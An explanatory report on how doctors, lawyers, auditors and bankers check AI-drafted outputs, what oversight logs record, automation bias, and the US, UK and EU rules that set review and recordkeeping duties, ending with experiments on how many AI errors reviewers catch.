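# How reviewers verify AI outputs in medical, legal and financial work, and how oversight logs change their behaviour

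## What a reviewer does with an AI output, and what the log records

Doctors, lawyers, bankers and auditors increasingly start from AI-written drafts. AI systems write clinic notes from the audio of a consultation, suggest precedents for legal briefs, and condense borrowers' accounts into memos for loan committees. Employers, regulators and professional bodies generally expect a qualified person, the reviewer, to check the draft before anyone relies on it. The reviewer signs the result and is responsible for it. Some of these systems also keep an oversight log, which records what the AI produced, what the reviewer did with it and when, and any reason the reviewer gave.

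AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes clinicians as moving from decision-maker to AI reviewer. The clinician accepts, rejects or revises a diagnosis or message from the AI instead of composing every one from scratch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into four steps: monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. In the paper's hospital example, a radiologist notices that an AI reading of a scan is wrong, judges that the error endangers the patient, decides to override it, and changes the report.

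The later steps depend on the radiologist noticing the error. That usually takes verification, which means checking the output against an independent source, such as the scan, the reported case or the ledger. Rereading a draft to see whether it makes sense is a weaker check, because AI systems write fluently whether or not the content is true.

### From draft to signature

An AI scribe is software that drafts the clinic note. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, describes how it works. A microphone captures the sound, speech recognition turns the sound into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a note. Each stage works only from the output of the previous one, so if the software confuses the speakers, a doctor's question about chest pain can end up in the note as the patient's complaint. In a simulated comparison of five products that Kuhn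 summarises, the drafts missed or garbled 26.3% of the key clinical elements on average. About three-quarters of the errors were omissions, which are easy to overlook because nothing in the draft shows that, for example, an allergy is missing.

The clinician could check the draft against the recording or the transcript, if either still exists. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) say in *For the record* that products differ in whether they keep them, and they prefer automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects the patient's privacy but removes the best evidence of what the patient said. The clinician then has to rely on memory, which may be hours old by the time of signing. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, clinicians with a scribe took a median of 17.3 hours to close the record of an encounter, down from 24.4 hours before they had it.

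Reading a draft note takes less time than correcting it. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that reading 248 drafts takes 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds each. This estimate is based on word counts and reading speed and includes no comparison. O'Kane and colleagues report that editing a draft took a mean of 4.5 minutes in simulation. For a clinician who sees twenty patients a day, reading the drafts would take 15 minutes and editing them would take an hour and a half.

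A legal brief gives the reviewer better sources to check against, but checking it takes longer. Lawyers support each point of law by citing an earlier case, and each citation contains several details to check: the parties' names, the volume and page where the decision appears, the exact page that supports the point, the court and the year. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sort the errors they found in real filings into five types. The case may not exist, the name may belong to a different case, the page may be wrong, the quotation may be altered, or the brief may misstate what the court held.

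A reviewer can find most errors of the first two types in moments by searching CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions, or Westlaw, a subscription database. To find the other three types, someone has to read the opinion. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gives an example from a real filing, which cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* for a quotation about lawyers' duties. The case is genuine and the reference is correct, but the quotation appears nowhere in the opinion. A reviewer who confirmed only that the case exists would have missed the error. Checking page numbers can also cost money, because for many cases only the commercial databases carry them.

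The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to "Cite-Check … the Cases Cited by the Other Side"* (2026) reproduces an order in which Judge Laurie Miller of Minnesota explains how looking up and reading the key cases exposed the fictitious ones. The order also mentions a faster method, Westlaw's Quick Check, which lists the authorities in an uploaded brief, but the judge declined to endorse it as a substitute.

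Good data on how long verification takes is hard to find. Lucio AI's *How Senior Lawyers Can Verify AI Legal Research Against Citation Hallucinations* allows two to three minutes per citation just to confirm that the case exists, but Lucio sells legal software, so the figure is a rough guide at best. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 citations from 323 federal appellate briefs, an average of about 87 per brief. At Lucio's rate, confirming that the cases in an average brief exist would take roughly three to four hours, not counting time to read the opinions. In the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj hypothesises that the effort of verification rises to match the time the AI saves, which would often leave the tools with negligible value. The estimate from Lucio's rate makes this hypothesis plausible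 for long briefs but does not confirm it.

In finance the typical output is a summary. FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, lists summarising and extracting information as the most common use of generative AI among its members. An AI-prepared credit memo might state a borrower's revenue, debts and repayment record and recommend a loan; an audit memo might conclude that a company's recorded sales agree with its invoices. The reviewer can trace each figure to the accounts, bank statements, contracts or ledger and redo the calculations. Unlike a consultation, these documents stay on file. Comparable timings are scarce, and the time needed depends on how many figures the reviewer traces. At an assumed minute each, forty figures would take forty minutes. Tracing also checks only what the memo contains, so the reviewer has to read the loan agreement to discover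 that the memo leaves out a condition the borrower has broken.

### The four results of a review

Suppose an AI tool marks a bleed on a head scan. The radiologist can accept this output by reporting the bleed, or override it, which here means rejecting it or replacing it with their own judgment. If the bleed is real, a radiologist who reports it has accepted a right output, and one who strikes it out has overridden a right output, which is under-reliance. If there is no bleed, a radiologist who reports one has accepted a wrong output, which researchers call over-reliance, and one who strikes it out has overridden a wrong output.

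Acceptance and override are visible on the screen, but someone has to establish separately whether the output was right, by asking a second expert, waiting to see what happens to the patient, or planting a known mistake in the work beforehand (a seeded error). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that experiments that count only how often people agree with an AI don't show whether they agreed when they should have. The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers override, has the same defect. The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers detect, avoids it, but calculating it requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

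Real documents are harder to sort into the four results than a scan with one question. Kuhn cites a simulation in which 70% of 44 draft notes contained at least one error, with a mean of 2.9 per note. If a clinician fixes one error in a note and misses two, they have overridden one wrong statement and accepted two others, but the log may record the note only as "edited". Experts also sometimes disagree about what is right. In Verma's study, three legal analysts judged whether citations supported the point at issue, and all three agreed on 90% of a small shared sample from court opinions and 80% of one from briefs.

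In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants could give their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the researchers could tell whether the advice had changed anyone's mind. In practice, a clinician with an AI scribe starts from the AI's draft, so there is no record of the note the clinician would have written alone.

A bypass means skipping a required check, for example by approving fifty items with one click or signing a document unread. It differs from acceptance, which means only that the output stood unchanged. If two clinicians sign equally accurate notes, one after comparing the draft with the transcript and the other after glancing at the patient's name, both have accepted a correct output, but only the second has bypassed the review. The difference matters when a draft is wrong. Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations*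 reports a bypass in which one lawyer drafted court motions containing invented cases, and two others put their names to the motions without reviewing them. The judge fined those two $1,000 each.

### Automation bias

Reviewers can also check an output and still get it wrong, because the AI's answer influences what they see. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong, or to miss what the automation fails to flag. For example, a radiologist may report a harmless shadow as a bleed because the tool marked it as one, even though they would have dismissed it on an unmarked scan. They may also miss a real bleed because the tool didn't mark it.

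The second form is harder to study from records. If the software opens a log entry only when it raises an alert, the log records neither a bleed that the software missed nor the reviewer's failure to find it. An AI scribe's omissions are similarly hard to study, because the log shows a signed note that looks complete.

AHRQ associates automation bias particularly with time pressure and heavy workload, which AI tools are often supposed to relieve. It separately lists a related problem, automation complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly when it is highly reliable. Reviewers may therefore miss most of the errors made by a tool that is usually right.

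### What the log contains

No single format for an oversight log exists, and the entries below are invented, but a fairly full one would have these fields.

| Field | Example entry | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown | The full draft note as it appeared on screen | Whether the reviewer read all of it |
| Model version | Product name, version number, date | Whether the reviewer knew that version's weaknesses |
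| Time open | 38 seconds | Whether anyone was looking at the screen |
| Edits | 12 words added, none deleted | Whether the reviewer checked the text left alone |
| Decision | Accepted, edited or overridden | Whether a check came before the decision |
| Reason | "Not clinically relevant", chosen from a menu | Whether that was the real reason |
| Name and time | The reviewer's login, 17:42 | Whether the account holder did the work |

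Actual logs often record less. FINRA suggests, but does not require, that firms store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people regularly review outputs for errors. Hospital record systems collect timings, such as minutes spent in notes per appointment, but for other purposes. In law, LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) describes a product that analyses the legal and factual citations in a document and gives law firm partners a report to keep as an audit trail. The report documents the state of the citations but doesn't show whether the partner opened it.

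The reason field is often empty unless the system has a reason requirement, which is a rule or screen that makes the reviewer write or select a justification before continuing. Gaube and colleagues include a recorded rationale in their oversight template for accountability and later audit.

No field in the log records whether the reviewer thought about the output. The closest measure is how long the output was open, which is better evidence of not reading than of reading. The emergency department drafts averaged about 180 words, so having one open for four seconds is strong evidence that nobody read it through. A draft left open for four minutes is weak evidence of reading, because the reviewer may have been on the phone.

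### Policy, procedure and proof

"Human review" can refer to a written policy, a working procedure, or proof that the procedure was followed. A commentary on the legal analysis site Mondaq takes this distinction from auditing, where practitioners have long separated the design of a control from its operation and from the evidence that it operated. The policy is a handbook statement that a person will review AI outputs. The procedure gives that person a chance of finding errors by providing access to the source documents, enough time, training in the tool's limits, and the authority to reject its output without penalty. Two reviewers can work under the same policy but very different procedures if one must clear several hundred items by the end of the day and the other only ten. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward reviewers for accepting outputs quickly rather than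 examining them critically.

Proof of review consists of records such as approvals, overrides, version histories and notes of what the reviewer consulted. These records can look complete and still be weak evidence. The Mondaq commentary observes that an approval record may show that someone approved an output without showing what information that person had or whether they evaluated the output independently.

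A court order quoted in Spill's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* shows how much a reviewer's description of her procedure can differ from what she did. The lawyer responsible told the court that she typically cross-checked case names, docket numbers and references by hand against legal databases, and confirmed that each authority supported the point. The court found it obviously false that she had done so in this case, because a manual check of any of the fabricated citations would have exposed it instantly. The court inferred the missing check from the errors in the filing, so if she had skipped the same steps on a draft that happened to be accurate, the filing would have given the court no reason to doubt her.

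## What laws and professional rules require reviewers to check and record

Most of the rules that make professionals responsible for AI output predate generative AI. An American lawyer who signs a brief vouches for it under a court rule from 1938, and an auditor documents a review under a standard from 2004. Both rules apply whether a colleague or a language model wrote the first draft. Legislators have since added a few rules aimed at AI, notably for health insurance. The European Union has adopted some of the most detailed ones but has postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest.

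Laws and professional rules are far clearer about who must check AI outputs than about how much checking is enough. They rarely require reviewers to record whether they agreed with the AI. Rules that require a written reason usually apply to decisions that go against someone, such as refusing a treatment or a loan.

### Clinical software

No general federal rule in the United States prescribes how a doctor must check an AI recommendation. Federal law addresses review indirectly, through the definition of a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for clinicians from that definition if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as single test results and published guidelines. It must support the clinician's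 decision rather than direct it. And it must let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier. To make independent review possible, the agency recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs the software needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The output should also alert the clinician to gaps in the individual patient's data, such as a missing or corrupted value. Because too much information can hinder this review, the agency recommends putting the facts most relevant to the decision first.

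A maker meets the condition by giving clinicians the materials for a review. Neither the statute nor the guidance requires anyone to find out whether clinicians use those materials in daily practice, or to log what they decide.

In its guidance, the agency does not accept that a clinician can independently review a recommendation in an emergency, partly because urgency increases automation bias. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood tests can therefore escape device regulation, while software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours cannot. This is one of the few places in the rules where lack of time counts against relying on human review. But the test considers only the urgency of the decision and ignores the reviewer's workload. The software still counts as reviewable when a doctor has forty routine recommendations to clear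 before lunch, even though that doctor may have no more time for each one than a doctor in an emergency.

A tool that marks bleeds on head scans is a medical device because it analyses images, even if radiologists carefully check its output. The FDA contrasts such tools with software that drafts a summary from a radiologist's own written findings for the radiologist to revise. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against the drafting software, provided it meets the other conditions.

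The guidance is not binding, although the statute behind it is. If software fails the conditions, it counts as a device, and its maker has to meet the requirements for devices. A clinician who skips the review breaks no rule in the guidance but may still face a malpractice claim or a complaint to the licensing board.

The main federal requirement for clinical notes is a signature. Hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, must ensure that the responsible person authenticates every entry in the medical record, with a date and time. This includes notes drafted by an AI scribe. The rule does not require the hospital to keep the AI's draft, so the signed note may be the only evidence of a review.

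### Insurance denials

State insurance laws regulate reviewers directly. Health insurers decide whether a requested treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it, and some use software to sort or assess the requests. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) prohibits an AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the Cohen Healthcare Law Group's *California's "Physicians Make Decisions Act" Regulates the Use of AI*.

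California law comes closer than most to defining an adequate check. It requires the reviewer to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. It does not specify whether the reviewer must open the medical record or may read a summary, which could be AI-written. It sets a maximum review time of five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one, but no minimum. An insurer that allowed reviewers thirty seconds per case would break no explicit time rule, though it would struggle to show that they had considered the patient's circumstances.

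Insurers must document a denial in more detail than an approval. When an insurer denies a request, it must explain the decision in writing, describe the criteria it used and give the clinical reasons. Its letter to the treating provider must also include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the denial. An approval need only specify the approved service. The law now reserves determinations of medical necessity to clinicians, but it leaves in place an older provision that lets other staff approve requests.

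If an AI tool recommends denying a request for a back operation, a reviewer who agrees has to give clinical reasons under their own name, while one who overrides the tool and approves the operation has almost nothing to write. The requirement to give reasons therefore makes agreeing with the AI more work than disagreeing with it. When the tool recommends approval, disagreeing is more work.

The California law does not require insurers to record what the tool recommended in each case. If the file omits the recommendation, a regulator cannot tell whether the reviewer accepted or overrode it. Insurers must let state regulators inspect the tool and must periodically review its performance, which would be hard to do without keeping some outputs, but the law does not specify which data to keep. The state can impose an administrative penalty for each failure to comply, and a wilful violation by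 a health plan is a crime.

Arizona chose a broader rule that does not mention AI. Under the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since the end of June 2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". This wording covers advice from software, a nurse or an outside contractor alike. An earlier version would have banned insurers from using AI to deny claims on medical grounds, according to an Arizona House of Representatives summary.

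The word "individually" rules out approving a batch of denials with one click, which plaintiffs accuse doctors at the insurer Cigna of doing. The word "solely" is weaker, because a director who reads the AI's recommendation and glances at the diagnosis has arguably not relied solely on the AI. The bill contains no recordkeeping rule and no penalty of its own, so enforcement depends on the state's general powers over insurers. Arizona also relaxed a related signature requirement in 2025. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* reports that medical directors no longer have to sign the written denial of a prior authorization, but insurers must keep an internal record of which director was responsible. That record doesn't show what the director read.

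### Court filings

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes the person who signs a filing responsible for checking it. A lawyer, or a party without a lawyer, must sign every filing. By presenting it to the court, they certify that they have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" and that, to the best of their knowledge, the legal arguments have a proper basis in law and the factual claims have, or are likely to have, supporting evidence. The drafters' 1983 notes list some of the circumstances that matter, including how much time the signer had to investigate.

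Rule 11 does not require lawyers to keep a record of the inquiry. Courts usually examine the inquiry only after an opponent or a judge has found a mistake. A judge may then order the lawyer to pay a penalty or the other side's costs, or order a non-financial sanction such as training, but the sanction must be no more than is needed to deter a repetition. The lawyer's firm is normally liable as well. Courts have used this rule or similar state rules to fine lawyers who filed invented cases, as with the $1,000 penalties described earlier.

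The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary body whose model ethics rules most states have adopted in some form, addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion derives a duty to verify AI output from the general duty of competence, and how much verification is required depends on the tool and the task. For court filings, lawyers must review the output, including the analysis and citations, and correct errors before submitting it.

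The opinion allows less checking for other work. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts does not necessarily have to read them all if they have already compared the tool's summaries with the originals for a smaller set and found them accurate. The opinion adds that a tool designed for legal work may need less independent verification, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on it.

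A commentary in the National Law Review calls this guidance wrong, quoting it from a Mississippi ethics opinion that copied the passage. There are good grounds for the objection. If a lawyer checks 30 summaries and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 10%, by a standard rule of thumb in statistics. Across 500 contracts, that could mean 50 faulty summaries. Good experience with a tool also leads to automation complacency. But reading all 500 contracts would remove most of the reason for using the tool, and sampling is a respectable method if the lawyer checks a large enough sample of contracts like the ones at hand. The opinion's weakness is that it sets no sample size or acceptable error rate.

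ABA opinions are advisory. State courts and disciplinary bodies enforce their own versions of the rules, with penalties from a reprimand to disbarment.

Some judges wanted a more explicit promise from lawyers about generative AI. In May 2023 Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas ordered lawyers to file a certificate stating either that they would not use it to draft any filing, or that a human being would check whatever it drafted against print reporters or traditional legal databases. The order was unusually clear about what counts as verification because it named the independent sources. But lawyers had to file the certificate when they first appeared in the case, often before they had drafted the briefs it covered, so it recorded only an intention to check.

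Other judges have issued their own orders with different requirements, so whether a lawyer must disclose AI use can depend on the judge. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a certificate for its own filings in late 2023 and dropped the proposal in June 2024. Rule 11 already makes lawyers responsible for false citations, so a certificate mainly adds a reminder and a clearer basis for punishing those who ignore it.

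England and Wales also rely mainly on lawyers' existing duties. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, decided in June 2025, the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. The court said its possible responses to a breach range from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the most serious cases, referral to the police.

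The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) is an interim report on whether the courts need new rules. The council advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, and its working group covers statements of case, witness statements and expert reports. Under the main proposals, as summarised in Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial. Most other documents would need no declaration about AI if they named the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them.

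The different treatment makes sense because a judge can look up a case cited in a legal argument, but nobody can check what a witness would have remembered without the AI's wording. Under the proposals, a name would still be the only evidence of review on most documents. The proposals are not yet rules, and the council has not yet published its final report.

### Audit files

Auditors work under some of the strictest documentation rules of any reviewer. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US, sets rules for supervision and records. Its supervision standard, AS 1201, makes the partner in charge responsible for the whole team's work. Supervisors must review that work to evaluate whether the team did it, documented it, met its objectives and reached conclusions that the results support. How closely they must look depends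 on factors such as the risk of a serious misstatement and the skill of the person who did the work.

The documentation standard, AS 1215, requires audit files to be clear enough that an experienced auditor with no connection to the job can understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. Firms must keep it for seven years.

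These requirements apply even if the reviewer changes nothing, so accepted work also leaves a record of review. The record identifies people, so if a junior auditor uses AI to draft a memo on whether sales agree with invoices, the file names the junior as the person who did the work and the manager as the reviewer. The standard does not specifically require auditors to keep the AI's original draft.

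Auditors must keep information that contradicts their final conclusions on significant issues and record how they dealt with it, which comes close to requiring an override log. If an AI tool flagged a group of sales as possibly fictitious and the auditor decided they were genuine, the rule could cover both the tool's output and the auditor's response. An auditor who accepted the tool's mistaken finding that the sales were genuine would have no contradiction to record.

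PCAOB staff published a report on generative AI in July 2024, after talking to audit firms and companies. The firms said they used the technology mostly for administration and research, and that employees remained responsible for work they produced with it. The report created no new duties, so how much review AI-assisted work needs still depends on the general standards. The PCAOB inspects audit firms, and poor documentation can be a violation even if the audit reached the right conclusion. The PCAOB can fine firms, bar individuals or revoke a firm's registration.

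### Banks, brokers and lenders

US bank regulators used to recommend that banks analyse overrides, the cases where staff ignored, altered or reversed a model's output. In joint guidance on the risks of relying on quantitative models such as credit scores, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011) and the Federal Reserve advised banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how those decisions turned out. If staff often overrode a model, or if their overrides consistently improved on it, the model probably needed revision.

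This approach treats the override rate mainly as evidence about the model. If a bank also tracks the results of overrides, it can see whether its staff were right to disagree. For example, if loan officers approve 200 applicants whom a credit model would have refused, the bank can later compare those borrowers' defaults with the model's predictions. The guidance separately recommended comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes, which would also cover the outputs that reviewers accepted. It therefore gave banks a way to judge both the model and its reviewers, but it did not bind them as a law does.

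The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced the 2011 document and dropped its recommendation to record and analyse overrides. The new guidance mentions adjustments to model output and describes documentation as helpful for tracking exceptions. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, but regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

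The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). It therefore covers a bank's statistical credit score but not an AI-written memo summarising the borrower's accounts for the loan committee. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls for such tools.

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* describes considerations for examiners, the officials who inspect banks. They include human approval for consequential decisions and records good enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions. The framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations, so a bank without such records has not broken a rule, but it gives the bank a good idea of what an examiner may want to see.

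Examiners had already begun to raise these subjects. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that AI had become part of every bank examination, according to one source, but that regulators were not yet prescribing particular controls. By October, regulators wanted to know whether people were still involved in key decisions and whether banks could audit AI agents' decisions, according to Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

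FINRA's Rule 3110 requires brokerage firms to supervise their staff and to review certain correspondence with customers. In 2024, FINRA told firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology, so an AI-drafted letter to a customer falls under the same supervision as any other. Merely opening a message does not count as reviewing it, and the record of a review has to identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action the firm took over a significant regulatory problem.

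Under that last provision, a log showing only that a supervisor had a message on screen for 38 seconds would not be sufficient evidence of review. But the rule does not define a sufficient review, and firms decide how much correspondence to review based partly on risk. FINRA can fine or suspend firms and individuals for poor supervision.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days to tell an applicant about a refusal. The lender must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. If an applicant passes the scoring model but a loan officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's own assessment. The regulation does not require an explanation when an officer overrides the model in the applicant's favor.

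Regulation B does not require a human to review the AI's decision. A fully automated refusal is lawful if the reasons given are accurate and the lender complies with the rest of the law. For consumer loans, the lender must keep the application and any written information used to evaluate it for 25 months, whether the loan was approved or refused. This appears to include an AI summary that the loan officer relied on. An auditor studying cases where officers accepted the AI's output would therefore have some of the material needed, but not the officers' reasons for agreeing. Applicants can sue for their losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 each.

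### The EU's rules on oversight and logs

The EU's AI Act connects human review and recordkeeping more directly than the American rules do. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, prices their life and health insurance, or helps courts research and interpret the law. Many medical devices that contain AI also qualify. A private law firm's research tool does not qualify, nor does an ordinary AI scribe unless it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

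Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias, which is named in the article. As in the FDA's guidance, most of this concerns what the design makes possible. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a bank or hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

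The "support" that the EU AI Act requires for reviewers could reasonably include enough time, but the Act sets no maximum caseload or minimum review time. Its only numerical standard for checking applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two qualified people must generally verify each match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to automatically record events that help people detect risks and monitor how the system operates. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

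The Act's general logging duty does not list acceptance, override or the reviewer's reason among the events to be logged. A hospital or lender could therefore keep extensive technical logs and still have no record of what its reviewers did. For remote identification systems, the Act does require logs to identify the people who verified the results. Six months is also a short time to keep logs in medicine and lending, where an error may take years to be discovered.

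None of these articles yet applies to high-risk systems. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the regulation is in force. According to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as credit-scoring software, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to technical standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Those standards may define oversight more precisely than the Act does.

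Once the duties apply, an organisation that neglects them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are lower for small companies.

### Who should be responsible for AI errors

Supporters of mandatory review argue that professionals have knowledge that the software lacks. Senator Becker's office argued in support of California's insurance law that an algorithm does not fully understand a patient's history and needs and can produce erroneous or biased decisions. Tanya Spirtos, president of the California Medical Association, added that AI should never replace a trained physician's expertise and compassion. A doctor may know, for example, that a patient has already tried the cheaper treatment the software recommends. Mandatory review also gives patients and clients someone to hold responsible. A court can fine a lawyer and a licensing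 board can suspend a doctor, which gives them a reason to check.

Another advantage is that regulators can allow useful tools into practice sooner, before they fully understand every weakness, because a qualified person checks the output before it affects the patient. Critics also see danger in this arrangement.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) argues that keeping a clinician in the loop moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. It describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool rates it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the output may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document and justify the decision, reassure the patient, and risk liability for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

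The doctor in this example has less work and less personal risk if they agree with the tool, even when their own judgment is better. Toro-Tobon and colleagues add that clinicians who are already short of time must now also detect errors in systems whose workings they cannot see. They consider it a fragile assumption that one person can both care for the patient and reliably act as the last safeguard against faulty software.

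The FDA's exemption is some of the best support for this argument. A software maker can avoid device regulation partly because a clinician can review the software's recommendations. The possibility of human review replaces some of the scrutiny the agency would otherwise apply, and no one has to show that the review catches errors.

The argument that responsibility shifts from developers to professionals fits some rules less well than others. The thyroid tool analyses an image, so in the US it would still be a medical device and its maker would still answer to the FDA. The EU Act also places duties on developers, including accuracy, risk management and the design of oversight itself, though these do not yet apply. Responsibility shifts most completely where the product is lightly regulated and the professional's duty is strict, as when a lawyer uses a general-purpose chatbot or a doctor uses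 an unregulated AI tool to draft notes.

Whether shifting responsibility to reviewers is harmful depends on how many errors they catch. Making a doctor responsible for a tool's mistakes protects patients with modest drawbacks if the doctor catches nearly all of them, but if the doctor misses many, the rule mostly determines whom to blame afterwards.

### The rules compared

None of the rules below sets a minimum review time or share of errors that reviewers must catch. When a reviewer changes nothing, only the audit and brokerage rules clearly require evidence of the review itself, not just a signature or name.

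| Work and place | Who must check | How much checking | Required record | If the duty is neglected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical recommendation software, US; guidance current since 29 January 2026 | The clinician, but the duties fall on the maker | The clinician must be able to review the basis independently | No record of the clinician's decision | The maker may have to meet device requirements |
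| Insurance denials, California; in force since January 2025 | A licensed, competent clinician | Consider the provider's advice, the history and individual circumstances | Written reasons and a named professional for denials | Administrative penalties; wilful violation by a health plan is a crime |
| Insurance denials, Arizona; in force since the end of June 2026 | The medical director | Individual review with independent judgment | The responsible director's identity, for prior authorization denials | General insurance enforcement |
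| Federal court filings, US; Rule 11 | Whoever signs or presents the filing | Inquiry reasonable under the circumstances | Signature; some judges add a certificate | Penalties, costs or other sanctions |
| Legal work generally, US; ABA Formal Opinion 512, advisory | The lawyer | Depends on the tool and the task | None specific to AI review | Discipline under state rules |
| Court documents, England and Wales; further rules proposed | The lawyer | Check AI research against authoritative sources | No general AI declaration at present | Costs, referral to a regulator or contempt |
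| Audits of listed companies, US | The audit team and its supervisors | Varies with risk and staff skill | Work done, evidence, reviewer and date, kept for seven years | Fines, bars or loss of registration |
| Bank models, US; guidance of April 2026, which excludes generative AI | The bank decides | Proportionate to the model's risk | No specific override record | No criticism for non-compliance alone |
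| Brokers' correspondence, US | A supervisor at the firm | Partly based on risk; opening a message is not enough | Reviewer, message, date and any significant action | Fines or suspension |
| Credit applications, US | No human check required | No standard for reviewing AI | Specific reasons for refusals; consumer application files kept for 25 months | Damages and regulatory action |
| High-risk AI, EU; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Trained people with authority to intervene | Effective oversight, with no general minimum | Automatic event logs, generally kept for at least six months | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

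## Controlled experiments on whether professionals catch AI errors

Controlled experiments can measure how many AI errors reviewers catch, because the researchers either plant the errors or compare the AI's work with an answer key. In most of them, professionals missed many errors, some of them life-threatening, but the share they missed varied widely with the task. Doctors caught about a third of the errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, whereas five out of six doctors removed an invented procedure from a discharge note.

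Reviewers who do worse with wrong advice than with right advice are following the AI to some extent, but they might have made the same mistakes without it. Comparing them with a group working without AI shows whether the wrong advice did harm, and comparing them with the AI's own score shows whether their review improved on it. Few experiments include both comparisons.

### Wrong advice on diagnoses

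*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms (breast X-rays) looked. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

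When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly and the very experienced rated 82.3% correctly. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%, so even the very experienced misjudged more than half of the images.

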